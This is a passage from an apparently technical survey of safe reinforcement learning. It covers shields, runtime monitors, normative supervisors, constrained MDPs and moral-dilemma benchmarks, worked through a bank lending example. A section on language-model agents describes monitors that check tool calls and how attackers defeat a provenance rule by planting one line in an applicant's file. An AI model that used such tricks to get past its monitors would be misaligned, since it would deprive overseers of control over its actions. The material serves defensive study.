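One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. If the valve opened at 94 litres, 6 more litres could flow in before it could close, so the shield keeps the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. The abstraction leaves out the heater's energy use because it is irrelevant to the rule. The designers did not know the energy use, and the agent had to learn it.

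Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield is correct and that it interferes as little as possible. Correctness follows by induction. The run starts in the winning region, and every state there has at least one action that keeps the run inside, so the shield can always allow an action and the run never reaches an error. Interference is minimal because the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, the action could lead to a violation that no later choice would be sure to prevent.

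Neither proof refers to how the agent learns or what it has learned, so the guarantee is fully structural. It holds only if the abstraction is right. If a burst pipe let in 5 litres a second, the tank would no longer behave as the abstraction describes, and the game counts any such departure as a win for the agent because nobody could have planned for it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) adds that a shield can keep a system out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system identifies the objects in front of it, which depends on the labelling function.

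### A refusal with a deadline

Suppose the bank's software automatically sends a refusal when a countdown reaches day 0, and the rule is that no application may be refused before a human reviews it. Each day, the assistant either waits or requests a review. Waiting can help because the applicant may send more documents.

If a review always takes one day, the error state is day 0 without a review. On day 1, waiting leads to that state and requesting a review avoids it, so the shield allows only the request. On day 2, waiting leads to day 1, where the assistant can still keep the rule, so the shield allows both actions.

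Now suppose a review may take two days. A request on day 1 could come too late, so no action on day 1 is safe and the software marks that state as dangerous. Waiting on day 2 leads to that state, so the assistant must request the review then.

| Days left, with no review requested | Review takes one day | Review may take two days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Wait or request | Wait or request |
| 2 | Wait or request | Request only |
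| 1 | Request only | No safe action |

Waiting on day 2 breaks no rule at the time, so a filter that examined only the current action would allow it. The shield blocks it because it could lead to a violation later. This precaution leaves the assistant less freedom. Even if 99 reviews in 100 take a single day, the assistant loses a day of gathering documents on every file to guard against the one that takes longer. A designer who allowed for three-day reviews would take away another day.

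Foresight also makes a shield stricter than side constraints as people usually understand them. The shield forbids waiting for documents, even though waiting wrongs nobody, because it could make a later wrong unavoidable. If reviews may take two days and the bank switches the assistant on at day 1, no shield exists. Koenighofer and colleagues note that the practical solution then is to lower the safety requirement, if the designers can.

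### Menus and corrections

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. A longer version of the shielding paper (2017) calls these shields preemptive and post-posed. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions. If reviews take one day, the list on day 1 has only one action. A post-posed shield replaces the agent's choice if it is unsafe, for example changing "wait" to "request a review". A post-posed shield works even on an agent that has finished training, whereas a preemptive shield requires an agent that can accept a list of options.

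A shield's corrections complicate training, because the reward that follows belongs to an action the agent did not choose. The designer can penalize the rejected action, but the final policy may still contain some unsafe choices. If the designer instead credits the rejected action with the reward that the replacement earned, the agent may come to choose unsafe actions routinely, since the shield always turns them into safe ones. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training. It interferes less if the agent submits a ranked list of actions and the shield takes the first safe one.

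Alshiekh and colleagues compared shielded and unshielded learners in several simulations:

- A robot had to visit marked places on a grid without hitting walls or a moving obstacle. On the larger grid, the only version to find the best route used ranked lists of three actions and no penalty for corrected choices.
- A car had to drive around a block. The unshielded car improved but was still crashing when training ended. The shielded car learned faster and never crashed.
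- In the water tank, all the learners found the best policy, and the shielded ones found it much sooner.
- In a version of the arcade game Pac-Man, the player has to clear a maze without touching a ghost. The shielded player cleared it in every game from the first one on.

Computing each shield took a few seconds at most. These results suggest that a shield can improve performance as well as safety. But in the grid, driving and Pac-Man tasks, a crash also reduced the agent's reward, so the shield blocked actions that the agent would have had to learn to avoid anyway. A moral rule often forbids an action that would earn reward, and blocking such an action gives up more reward. Koenighofer and colleagues also warn that a restrictive shield can slow learning by preventing exploration, and that realistic environments may have too many states to analyse, although current methods can handle billions.

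### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider proved that monitors that watch a run and can intervene only by halting it can enforce only safety properties, the rules that forbid bad events. Such a monitor has to decide from the steps it has seen so far. It rejects a run after finitely many steps, and it would halt every other run that begins with those steps at the same point. So every forbidden run has a finite beginning that no continuation can make acceptable, which is the defining feature of a safety property.

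The result sets only an upper limit, since a halting monitor cannot enforce every safety property. For example, "no refusal before review" is a safety property, but halting the assistant on day 1 would guarantee a violation because the countdown would continue. The shield can enforce this property by replacing waiting with a request. A monitor also cannot enforce impartiality or confidentiality, because it observes only one run and cannot compare it with others.

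Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later analysed monitors that can also suppress actions and insert new ones, which they called edit automata. Such a monitor can hold actions back until they form an acceptable sequence. For example, a halting monitor cannot enforce the liveness property that a letter of reasons eventually follows every refusal, but an edit automaton can queue each refusal until its letter is ready and then release both. It cannot hold back an appeal that an applicant has already made, so to enforce the rule that every appeal eventually receives an answer, it would have to be able to produce an acceptable answer itself.

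Shields can partly help with rules of this kind by keeping the agent out of states where success has become impossible. Koenighofer and colleagues use the example of a delivery drone that should eventually arrive, where a shield can stop it from draining its battery on the way. The drone will then arrive if the agent keeps trying every permitted action from time to time. Without that assumption, the shield must at some point force the drone towards its destination, and any such intervention may come too early, because the agent might have arrived unaided.

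### Accepting a small risk

A drone cannot rule out that another aircraft will swerve into it, so under worst-case assumptions it might never take off. Probabilistic shields replace the worst case with a limit on risk. Let V_h(s) be the lowest achievable probability of breaking the rule within h steps from state s. It is 1 if s already breaks the rule, and otherwise V₀(s) = 0 and

V_h(s) = min_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V_{h−1}(s′).

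The sum is the risk of a violation if the system takes action a and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows the action if this risk is at most a threshold ε. The number of steps has to be finite because a small risk that recurs forever will almost certainly lead to a violation eventually.

In the refusal example, suppose 4% of reviews take two days and the rest take one. A request on day 1 then carries a 4% risk, so waiting on day 2 carries at least the same risk. The shield lets the assistant wait on day 2 if ε = 0.05, but not if ε = 0.03. If the assistant waits on day 2 with 1,000 files, about 40 people will receive refusals that nobody had reviewed.

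The threshold applies to each decision separately, so the total risk over a run can exceed it. Koenighofer and colleagues describe an agent that can take a risky action at any of four steps. The total risk stays below 10% if the agent takes the action once, but not if it takes it twice. Their shield allows the action every time, because the agent could always act safely afterwards. If each use carries a risk of 8%, an agent that takes the action at all four steps has a 1 − 0.92⁴, or about 28%, chance of breaking the rule. Designers can instead build shields that count past risks, but these are harder to compute and block actions because of dangers that have already passed. Limiting average harm over whole runs requires the constrained decision processes described in the next section.

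Koenighofer and colleagues tested shields with three risk thresholds (ε) on a simulated drone that delivers packages between buildings, with a 5% chance at each step that wind would push it off course. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest and narrowest route. With ε = 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls. With ε = 0, it went all the way around and ended with a lower reward. The drone learned faster and earned more reward with either of the shields that tolerated some risk than with no shield or the absolute one.

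### Moral and legal norms

Unlike engineering requirements, moral and legal norms have exceptions and conflict with one another, and some apply only after someone has broken another norm. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022), in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, examine how far temporal logic can express these features.

They first prove that no temporal-logic formula can express "p is obligatory" if a run satisfies the formula exactly when it complies with the obligation. The formula's negation would have to mean "p is not obligatory", which is a permission. No run can violate a permission, so every run would satisfy the negation. A run that complied with the obligation would then satisfy both the formula and its negation, which is a contradiction.

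Temporal logic can still describe the runs that violate no norms, which is all a shield needs. The norm "when q holds, p is obligatory" becomes G(q → p), with any exceptions written into q. Neufeld and colleagues give an algorithm that derives such formulas from a set of norms. It takes exponential time but has to run only once, before training.

Duties that apply only after a violation are harder for a shield to handle. In the standard example, the philosopher James Forrester's "gentle murder", Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if he does, he ought to do it gently. In temporal logic the two duties become G(¬murder) and G(murder → gentle). Every run that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, since it contains no murder. A shield computed from both is therefore the same as one computed from the first alone, and it gives no guidance once the first duty has been violated. Without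 the first duty, the shield would permit gentle murder. A bank would have the same problem with the rules "send no refusal before review" and "if one goes out, withdraw it the same day".

Neufeld and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a merchant gathers goods in a forest and carries them to market. A pacifist merchant must avoid areas where bandits attack and, if attacked, must hand over the goods. The only way out of the merchant's home leads through such an area. Under the full set of norms in temporal logic, the merchant can never leave. Without the first norm, the best permitted route runs through a second bandit area that the merchant could have avoided. (Neufeld and colleagues picked out these routes by hand and did not run the formulas as shields.)

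An older design by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, the normative supervisor, gave the intended result, in which the merchant surrenders the goods in the first area and avoids the second. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022) describes the design. The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations and permissions in which stronger norms can override weaker ones. At every step, a theorem prover works out which actions the norms forbid, and the agent takes the one it ranks highest among the rest. If every action breaks a norm, the supervisor looks for the lesser evil by scoring each action on the number of norms that support it minus the number it overrides, so grave and trivial norms count equally.

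The tests used Pac-Man with rules that lower the score of an agent that obeys them. A special pellet makes the ghosts edible for a while, and eating a ghost earns a bonus. Each row of the table covers 1,000 games played by an agent that had learned to hunt ghosts.

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.04 |
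| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79 (all orange) |
| Eat no ghosts, and keep off the special pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts, and keep out of the areas around the pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

The ban on eating ghosts lowered the agent's score by about a quarter but barely reduced its wins. The prover took about a millisecond per decision on average, and about 46 milliseconds for the rare lesser-evil decisions. The agent still ate around 43 ghosts in 1,000 games because the supervisor checks only the next move, so it does not stop the agent from entering a corridor where edible ghosts can close in from both sides. Neufeld and colleagues prove that every move breaks the norm only when the agent is trapped between two ghosts or in a dead end.

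The last two rows show how guaranteeing compliance hurt the agent's performance. If the agent keeps off the pellets, the ghosts never become edible, so compliance is guaranteed much as it would be with an absolute shield. The agent could in theory still win without touching the pellets, but it had not been trained for the extra rule and often stood still because its preferred route was blocked. Training it with the rule in place might remove much of the loss in the fourth row. The fifth rule put some of the ordinary food out of reach, which made winning impossible.

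The supervisor handled duties after a violation as intended. When Neufeld and colleagues added the norm "if you eat a ghost, do it while standing still", the supervisor recommended only stopping to a trapped agent. In another test, they permitted the agent to keep eating ghosts after its first violation. The agent then broke the original norm 55 times in 1,000 games, up from about 43, which they attribute to the extra reward it collected during training. The increase could easily be chance, but it is reasonable to worry that rewards earned through violations can teach an agent to get into situations where violations are unavoidable.

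More recent work from the same group moves the norms into training. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) attach a separate penalty to each norm. They chose penalties because an agent can collect rewards for compliance by doing nothing. In one small example, a merchant is forbidden to cut wood. The reward for obeying had to exceed 103 points to outweigh the profit from the wood, but it also had to stay below 60 so that the merchant wouldn't do better by loitering in the forest and collecting the reward at every step. With separate penalties for entering danger and for failing to surrender the goods, a pacifist merchant behaved as intended.

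*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) extends this method to neural networks and to conflicting norms. One norm required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points, and a second, less important norm forbade eating ghosts. Without penalties, an agent broke the first norm in 73% of games and ate 3.6 ghosts per game. With them, it broke the first norm in 4% of games and ate 1.03 ghosts per game, close to the one ghost the first norm required. A different learning algorithm broke the first norm in 41% of games and won only 18%.

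Neufeld and colleagues also argue against ranking norms so strictly that no gain on a lower norm can justify any loss on a higher one. If avoiding collisions ranked first, a self-driving car would never drive, because driving always carries some risk of collision. Their method allows a small loss on one norm for a large gain on another. Because it weighs violations against each other, it gives up both the side constraint and the structural guarantee. However, the agent learns to take its norms into account when planning, which the supervisor could not make it do.

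### Rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, such as programs that send email or change a database. Nobody can write a small, complete model of what the people and websites it deals with might do. Enforcement systems for such agents therefore mostly check each proposed call against rules instead of solving a game in advance.

*AgentSpec* (2025) introduces a language for writing these rules. Each rule has a trigger, such as a money transfer, a condition, such as an amount above a threshold, and a response, such as asking the user to confirm. In its tests, the rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions by agents controlling simulated robots, while adding only milliseconds of delay. Such a rule could stop the lending assistant from sending a refusal that nobody had reviewed, but it would not help with the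 automatic refusal on day 0, because the assistant makes no call for the rule to intercept.

A shield needs a record of the run to enforce rules about order and history. *VIGIL* (2026) checks temporal rules against the whole sequence of tool calls. It turns each decision into one query to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical constraints can all hold together. *SoK: Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026) describes TemporalGuard, which applies rules about the past to conversations. Such rules can require an alarm within a fixed number of steps, but they cannot limit the rate of false alarms over the past month, because that requires a richer logic that can count.

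These systems differ in how much they leave to a trained model, and the difference determines what they can guarantee.

| What settles whether an action goes ahead | Example for the lending assistant | What the guarantee depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed test on data | The file's review field contains an officer's signature | The accuracy of the data |
| A fixed rule applied to a model's labels | No letter that a classifier labels "misleading" goes out | The classifier |
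| A person's confirmation | An officer approves each refusal | The officer's attention |
| A model acting as judge | A second language model decides whether a letter is acceptable | The judge's learned values |

Only the approach in the first row relies on neither learned values nor case-by-case human judgement. TemporalGuard must translate messages into true-or-false statements before applying its logic, so errors in translation can make its conclusions wrong. One of AgentSpec's responses is to have the agent examine its own conduct, which leaves the decision to the model that the rule was meant to restrain.

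Fixed tests can also improve an agent's work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) used short Python checks on the details of a tool call and the state of the database. Blocking forbidden calls raised task success on a benchmark that scores the final state of the database, because those calls would have silently corrupted the data beyond repair. But success will fall if the rule forbids the most effective way to finish the task, as the ban on special pellets did.

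False alarms are another drawback. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and Basagiannis (2026) ran an existing monitor for temporal rules on recorded runs from three public test collections. The generic rules raised an alarm on 29.3% of harmless runs, according to a summary in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026). Kekatos and colleagues attribute this more to the records than to the logic. The records rarely show whether anyone approved an action and never include the time, so a rule such as "no transfer without prior approval" flags every transfer. Because they replayed old runs, they could not measure how blocking would have affected the agents' work.

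Rules worked better when the records showed where each piece of information came from, but attackers can forge that history. Suppose a rule lets the assistant send documents only to addresses that already appear in the applicant's file. An attacker can satisfy this rule by getting one line with a new address into the file. In the recorded runs, a single planted line defeated a simple check of this kind in 94% to 99% of the cases the check would otherwise have caught. To enforce "no refusal before review", the bank has to keep the record of reviews where neither the assistant nor text in an applicant's letter can change it.

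## Limiting expected harm with constrained decision processes

Designers cannot forbid every kind of harm. Any bank that refuses loans will sometimes refuse someone wrongly, so a shield that allowed no risk of this would have to stop the bank from refusing anyone. A shield with a risk threshold limits the risk of each decision separately, so the small risks it permits can add up. A constrained Markov decision process limits the total harm a policy causes on average, and the agent maximizes its reward within that limit. The standard textbook is Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Its publisher, Routledge, describes it as a study of controllers with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput.

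### Solving for the best policy within a budget

A constrained MDP adds a cost function C and a budget d to an ordinary MDP. The problem is to

maximize E[Σₜ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗC(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d,

where R is the reward and γ the discount. A designer can include several costs, each with its own budget.

If the designer knows the transition probabilities T, a linear program can find the exact solution. Its unknowns are the state-action frequencies μ(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. Total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so the problem becomes:

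maximize Σ μ(s, a)R(s, a)

subject to

- Σₐ μ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′)μ(s, a) for every state s′
- Σ μ(s, a)C(s, a) ≤ d
- μ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a.

The first condition keeps the frequencies consistent by requiring the agent to act in a state as often as it starts there, with probability p₀, or arrives there from elsewhere. To recover the policy, the designer divides μ(s, a) by its sum over all actions in state s, which gives the probability of taking action a there.

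Suppose the bank can handle each application in two ways. A fast process is worth 10 to the bank per application and wrongly refuses 8% of applicants. A careful process is worth 6 and wrongly refuses 2%. The bank limits wrongful refusals to 5% of applicants overall. If x is the share of applications that go through the fast process, the average value is 10x + 6(1 − x) = 6 + 4x, and the percentage of wrongful refusals is 8x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + 6x. The limit therefore requires x ≤ ½. Since the value rises with x, the best policy uses each process for half the applications and has an average value of 8. Without the limit, the bank would always use the fast process and get 10, so the limit lowers the average value by 2.

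The best policy here is a mixture. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, notes that an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy that is best from every starting point. With one constraint, the optimum may require a mixture of two deterministic policies. If the bank insisted on treating every application the same way, it would have to use the careful process throughout and would lose 4 because of the limit.

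Another way to solve the problem is to subtract a penalty, λ, for each percentage point of wrongful refusals. This penalty is called a Lagrange multiplier. The fast process then scores 10 − 8λ and the careful one 6 − 2λ, so the two scores are equal at λ = ⅔. The bank should always use the fast process if λ is lower, and always the careful one if λ is higher. At exactly ⅔, the limit on wrongful refusals determines the mixture. This value of λ also measures how much the bank would gain from a looser limit. Raising the limit from 5% to 6% would let the bank use the fast process two thirds of the time and earn 8⅔, which is ⅔ more.

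Beutler and Ross's *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint* uses such a multiplier to turn a problem with a limit on average cost into one without a limit. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (1998) shows that, for a broad class of constrained MDPs, this approach has no duality gap, meaning that the right multiplier recovers the exact value of the constrained optimum. In the example, the best penalized score plus λ times the budget is an upper bound on what the bank can earn within its limit. The bound is 10 when λ is 0, 9 when λ is 1, and 8, the true optimum, when λ is ⅔.

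A fixed limit on harm still holds when the stakes rise, but a fixed penalty may no longer deter it. If the fast process became worth 100, a bank with a fixed penalty of ⅔ would use it for everyone and wrongly refuse 8% of applicants. A bank with the fixed limit would still use it half the time, and the penalty implied by the limit would rise to about 16.

### What an average leaves unprotected

If 1,000 people apply, the fast process wrongly refuses 40 of its 500 applicants and the careful one 10 of its 500. The overall rate is 5%, but the half assigned to the fast process face a risk of 8%. Assigning applicants by lottery would give everyone the same 5% risk before the draw, which some people would consider fair, but the linear program does not require a lottery. If half the applicants live in the north of the city and half in the south, the bank can use the fast process for the north and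 the careful one for the south, with the same value and as many wrongful refusals. If speed is worth even slightly more to the bank in the north, this becomes the single best policy. A limit on average harm can therefore concentrate the harm on one group without any prejudice in the data or the model.

Designers can tighten the limit in several ways. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani et al., 2026), a set of test tasks for safe learning, requires expected cost to stay within the budget from every starting state. If the starting state includes an applicant's neighbourhood, the bank must keep wrongful refusals at or below 5% in the north and the south separately. Half the people in each neighbourhood may still face an 8% chance of wrongful refusal. To ensure that nobody faces more than 5% once the bank has chosen their process, it would have to use the careful process for everyone, which is worth 6.

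A limit on tail risk restricts the worst cases instead of the average. Suppose one system wrongly refuses 8% of applicants every day, while another wrongly refuses everyone on 8 days out of 100 and no one on the rest. A limit on expected cost treats them as equal. Conditional value at risk, a common measure of tail risk, averages the cost over a chosen fraction of cases, starting from the worst. Over the worst tenth of days, this average is 8% for the first system and 80% for the second.

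A budget of zero makes the constraint an absolute prohibition, because harm that is never negative can average zero only if violations have zero probability. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that positive budgets suit soft constraints, such as limits on a robot's battery use, and that designers should set the budget to zero when any violation would be catastrophic. The bank could not meet a zero budget with its existing processes, since even the careful one makes mistakes. It would have to find a better process, approve everyone or stop lending.

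### Moral theories as constraints

*Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) uses the same linear program to make a planner follow a moral theory. The designer describes the task as an ordinary MDP and writes the moral requirement as a separate constraint. The planner finds the most valuable policy that satisfies the constraint. Svegliato and colleagues prefer this to adding moral penalties to the reward, because small changes to an objective can cause large changes in behaviour, as when the bank switches abruptly between processes at λ = ⅔.

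They encode three theories:

- Divine command theory becomes a list of forbidden states. The policy may never take an action that has any chance of leading to one, so T(s, a, f)μ(s, a) = 0 for every state s, action a and forbidden state f.
- Prima facie duties, the philosopher W. D. Ross's term for duties that can conflict with and outweigh one another, become penalties. Each state that neglects a duty adds a penalty, and the expected total must not exceed a tolerance τ. This is a constrained MDP with τ as its budget.
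- Virtue ethics becomes a set of example runs by a moral exemplar. The agent may take an action in a state only if the exemplar does so in one of the examples.

Svegliato and colleagues acknowledge that these encodings simplify the theories. The first form fits any list of absolute bans, religious or secular. The third form takes its moral content from demonstrations, but the planner looks them up without generalizing, so it needs an example for every state in which the agent has to act. If a designer used a trained model to extend the examples to new states, the constraint would depend on learned values. The published constraint also caps μ(s, a) at 1 for permitted actions, which limits how often the agent can repeat each one. This limit appears unintended.

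The price of morality is the largest difference, over all states, between the value of the best unconstrained policy and that of the best policy that satisfies the moral constraint:

ψ = maxₛ |V*(s) − V*_ρ(s)|.

Here V* is the value without the constraint and V*_ρ is the value with it. The bank example has only one state, so its price of morality is 2.

Svegliato and colleagues calculated this loss in value for a simulated car that crosses a city as quickly as possible. On each road, pedestrian traffic is light with probability 0.8 and heavy with probability 0.2. The car then drives at the speed limit, 10 miles per hour above it or 10 below. The table gives the loss as a percentage of the unconstrained value for three journeys.

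| Constraint | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never exceed the speed limit | 15% | 15% | 20% |
| Also never drive at the limit in heavy traffic | 21% | 22% | 28% |
| Duties to drive smoothly and carefully, tolerance 3 | 16% | 17% | 24% |
| The same duties, tolerance 6 | 12% | 12% | 21% |
| The same duties, tolerance 9 | 8% | 7% | 19% |
| Follow examples of cautious driving | 21% | 22% | 28% |
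| Also follow examples that avoid highways and crowded places | 41% | 94% | 30% |

The second and sixth rows match to two decimal places, although one encodes divine command theory and the other virtue ethics. The cautious examples show a car driving at the speed limit in light traffic and below it in heavy traffic, which is also the quickest way to drive under the two bans. The added travel time thus depended much more on the particular rules than on the theory behind them, and it was highest where the rules forced the car onto a different route.

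In a small user study, seven experts in planning and robotics tried to enforce the same requirement by writing a constraint and by changing the reward function. The car could commit a lesser violation, such as speeding in light traffic, at most once per journey on average, and could never speed in heavy traffic. Every policy produced with the constraint met the requirement and was as fast as possible. Most policies produced by changing the reward function either broke the requirement or were slower than necessary. The constraint also took less time to write, an average of 24 minutes compared with 45 for the reward function. However, the requirement favored the constraint because it limited an expected number of violations. A fixed penalty tends to produce a policy that either exceeds such a limit or stays further below it than necessary.

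As with a shield, the guarantee depends on the designer's model and rules. Svegliato and colleagues give the example of a car whose constraint covers pedestrians but leaves out wildlife. If no policy satisfies the constraint, the planner returns nothing. In that case, they advise developers to reconsider the system.

### Counting the effects on other people

The car's duties refer only to its own speed and surroundings. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, add a model of everyone whose interests count. Each member i of this "moral community" has a set of possible states and a value function Vᵢ, which measures how well off the member is in each of them. Nashed and colleagues use these models to encode three more ideas:

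- The Golden Rule forbids any action that would lower any member's expected value by more than τ.
- Act utilitarianism requires an action for which the members' total expected value is within τ of the highest total available.
- The veil of ignorance, John Rawls's test of choosing without knowledge of one's own position, covers certain features, such as which lane a car is in. The agent's value must be within τ of the value of any member whose situation is otherwise the same.

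Unlike a budget for average harm, the Golden Rule constraint protects each person separately. Under act utilitarianism, a large loss to one person can be acceptable if others gain enough.

Nashed and colleagues tested the constraints on cars merging from two lanes into one, where a car loses 1 point for each step of delay. A car with the right of way can let another in or continue, and without a constraint it always continues. The act utilitarian car always gave way when τ was below 1.8, gave way in some states between 1.8 and 3.8, and never gave way above that. Under the Golden Rule, the car gave way in some states when τ was below 0.48 and never above that. Under the veil of ignorance, there was no solution until τ reached a threshold between 1.50 and 1.78, depending on which features the veil covered. None of these theories specifies how large τ should be, so the designer's choice of τ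 largely determined how readily the car gave way.

When Nashed and colleagues added a risk of accidents in some states, the Golden Rule had no solution for any τ below 0.5. They consider this an advantage because it makes developers ask whether an autonomous system is appropriate at all. Act utilitarianism always has a solution, however bad the options are.

These constraints also need an accurate model of how the agent affects others. When Nashed and colleagues replaced that model with a uniform guess, the act utilitarian car never gave way at any tolerance. In traffic, delay is a reasonable measure of how well off a driver is. A lending system would need a comparable measure of how well an applicant's life is going, which its designers would have to write by hand or learn from data about what people value.

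*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) reverses the roles of task and morality. It limits the task's cost and, among the policies within that limit, chooses the one with the least "non-acceptability". A possible outcome counts against a policy if, according to some moral theory, another policy could have led to a better outcome and was also expected to do better. Each such objection is weighted by the outcome's probability. Designers can rank the theories or treat them as equals.

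The test case is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla without permission. Until a delivery arrives in 200 minutes, Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each ten-minute step without insulin, and Carla would have a 10% chance without hers. If Hal's and Carla's welfare rank equally, the planner has Hal take the insulin, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. Adding an equally ranked ban on stealing raises the non-acceptability to 0.237 but does not change the decision. If Carla's welfare ranks first, Hal stays at home.

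Unlike the planner of Svegliato and colleagues, this one returns the least objectionable policy when every option violates some theory, as long as at least one policy fits the task budget. It excludes mixed policies, partly for simplicity and partly because Kolker and colleagues suggest that randomness may be unacceptable in ethical decisions. The planner is practical only for small problems, because the number of histories it must compare can grow exponentially. The insulin case had 286 combinations of state and time.

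### Staying within a budget while learning

A linear program needs the transition probabilities and a manageable number of states. Reinforcement learning can work without either, but an agent that learns from experience must find out which behaviour causes too much harm, and it may exceed the limit while learning.

Lagrangian methods learn the price and the policy together. After each round of experience they update the price by

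λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured cost − d)),

where η is a step size. Suppose the bank starts at λ = 0 with η = 0.1. It uses the fast process for the first three rounds, with 8% wrongful refusals each time, while λ rises from 0 to 0.9. At that price the careful process is better, so the bank switches and λ falls to 0.6, which makes the fast process better again. From the third round on, the two processes alternate. The average from then on is 5%, but no single round meets the limit exactly, and if training stops after a fast round, the bank is left with a policy that wrongly refuses 8%. Neural networks usually change more gradually than this, but their costs can overshoot in the same way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that these methods may violate constraints while the multiplier is still adapting.

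Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, restricts each update instead. Let Δ be the change in the network's parameters, g and b the estimated slopes of reward and cost, and J the current policy's expected cost. CPO solves

maximize g·Δ subject to J + b·Δ ≤ d and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

The first condition keeps the predicted cost after the update within the budget. The second uses a matrix H to measure how much the policy changes, and limits that change so that the predictions stay reasonably accurate. If no small step can bring the cost within budget, CPO ignores reward and reduces cost. The slopes are estimated from a limited sample of experience and are accurate only near the current policy, so the true cost can still exceed the budget.

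Both approaches have exceeded their limits in recent experiments. *SteinGate* (2026), which tests a new method for controlling tail risk, reports that Lagrangian methods stayed above the limit during training and that CPO stayed close to or above it. Tomilin and colleagues trained simulated robots on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with a budget of 25 per run. In their comparison of four methods on a humanoid with a speed limit, all four were within the budget by the end of training, but three had exceeded it earlier, one of them by more than 25 on average.

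The table shows how often several methods were within the budget after training. It also shows on how many of the 24 task levels each method earned the highest reward among the policies within the budget.

| Method | How it treats cost | Within budget | Best reward within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts a fixed penalty | 50% | 1 |
| P3O | Increases the penalty after violations | 71% | 8 |
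| FOCOPS | Restricts each update | 83% | 6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Learns the price | 96% | 2 |

PPO-Lagrangian was the most reliable but seldom earned the most reward. "Within budget" here means that the average over test runs was at most 25, so single runs may have exceeded that. Tomilin and colleagues also varied the budget for PPO-Lagrangian and found that cutting it from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it to 35 increased it. The linear program also has diminishing returns, because the best policy uses the first units of a budget where they add the most reward.

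A cost budget of zero is even harder to meet. Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealized version of their method, SB-TRPO, reaches zero cost in any finite MDP where this is possible. Each update must achieve only a fixed share of the available cost reduction, which leaves room to improve reward. In practice, SB-TRPO completed 66% of runs without a violation on a task where a simulated car had to reach goals without touching hazards. CPO reached 82% but earned negative reward, and PPO-Lagrangian reached 45%. Wagner and colleagues suspect that rare cost signals and sampling noise partly explain why SB-TRPO still falls short of zero violations, and they recommend additional safeguards in deployment. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports much better results on other tasks, with violation rates below 0.5% on two of four simulated robot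 tasks and rewards close to the best of the competing methods.

None of these learning methods provides a structural guarantee, because the network can still represent a policy that exceeds the budget. Developers have to measure the finished policy for assurance, just as they checked the credit network for monotonicity. The exact linear program provides a stronger guarantee, because any solution it returns satisfies the budget whatever the reward function is, as long as the transition probabilities and costs are correct.

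### Moral dilemmas as a test

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 98 simulated dilemmas based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone intervenes. In one, five people die if the agent does nothing. The agent can instead pull a lever to divert the trolley towards three people, or push a bystander onto the track, which kills the bystander but saves the five. The agent's reward depends on reaching a goal quickly, and a separate cost records moral violations.

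A "morality chain" ranks the norms, and a policy's score is a weighted average of how well it follows each one. The weights make even a small improvement on a higher norm count for more than perfect compliance with all the lower ones. With two norms, they are typically 200 and 1. The scores for the three options depend almost entirely on the ranking:

| Option | Score if "do not harm anyone personally" ranks first | Score if "minimize deaths" ranks first |
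|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 0.004 | 0.796 |

In the first column, the difference between five deaths and three is only 0.002, so an agent can score almost perfectly and still ignore an easy way to save two lives.

Rosen and colleagues tested several learners on 14 combinations of a scenario and a ranking. A standard learner that subtracted a fixed penalty for moral cost came first in all 14, with scores from 0.786 to 0.996. CPO beat random behaviour in 12. PPO-Lagrangian scored below random behaviour in 13, and in four of the 14 it scored exactly the same as a learner that ignored moral cost.

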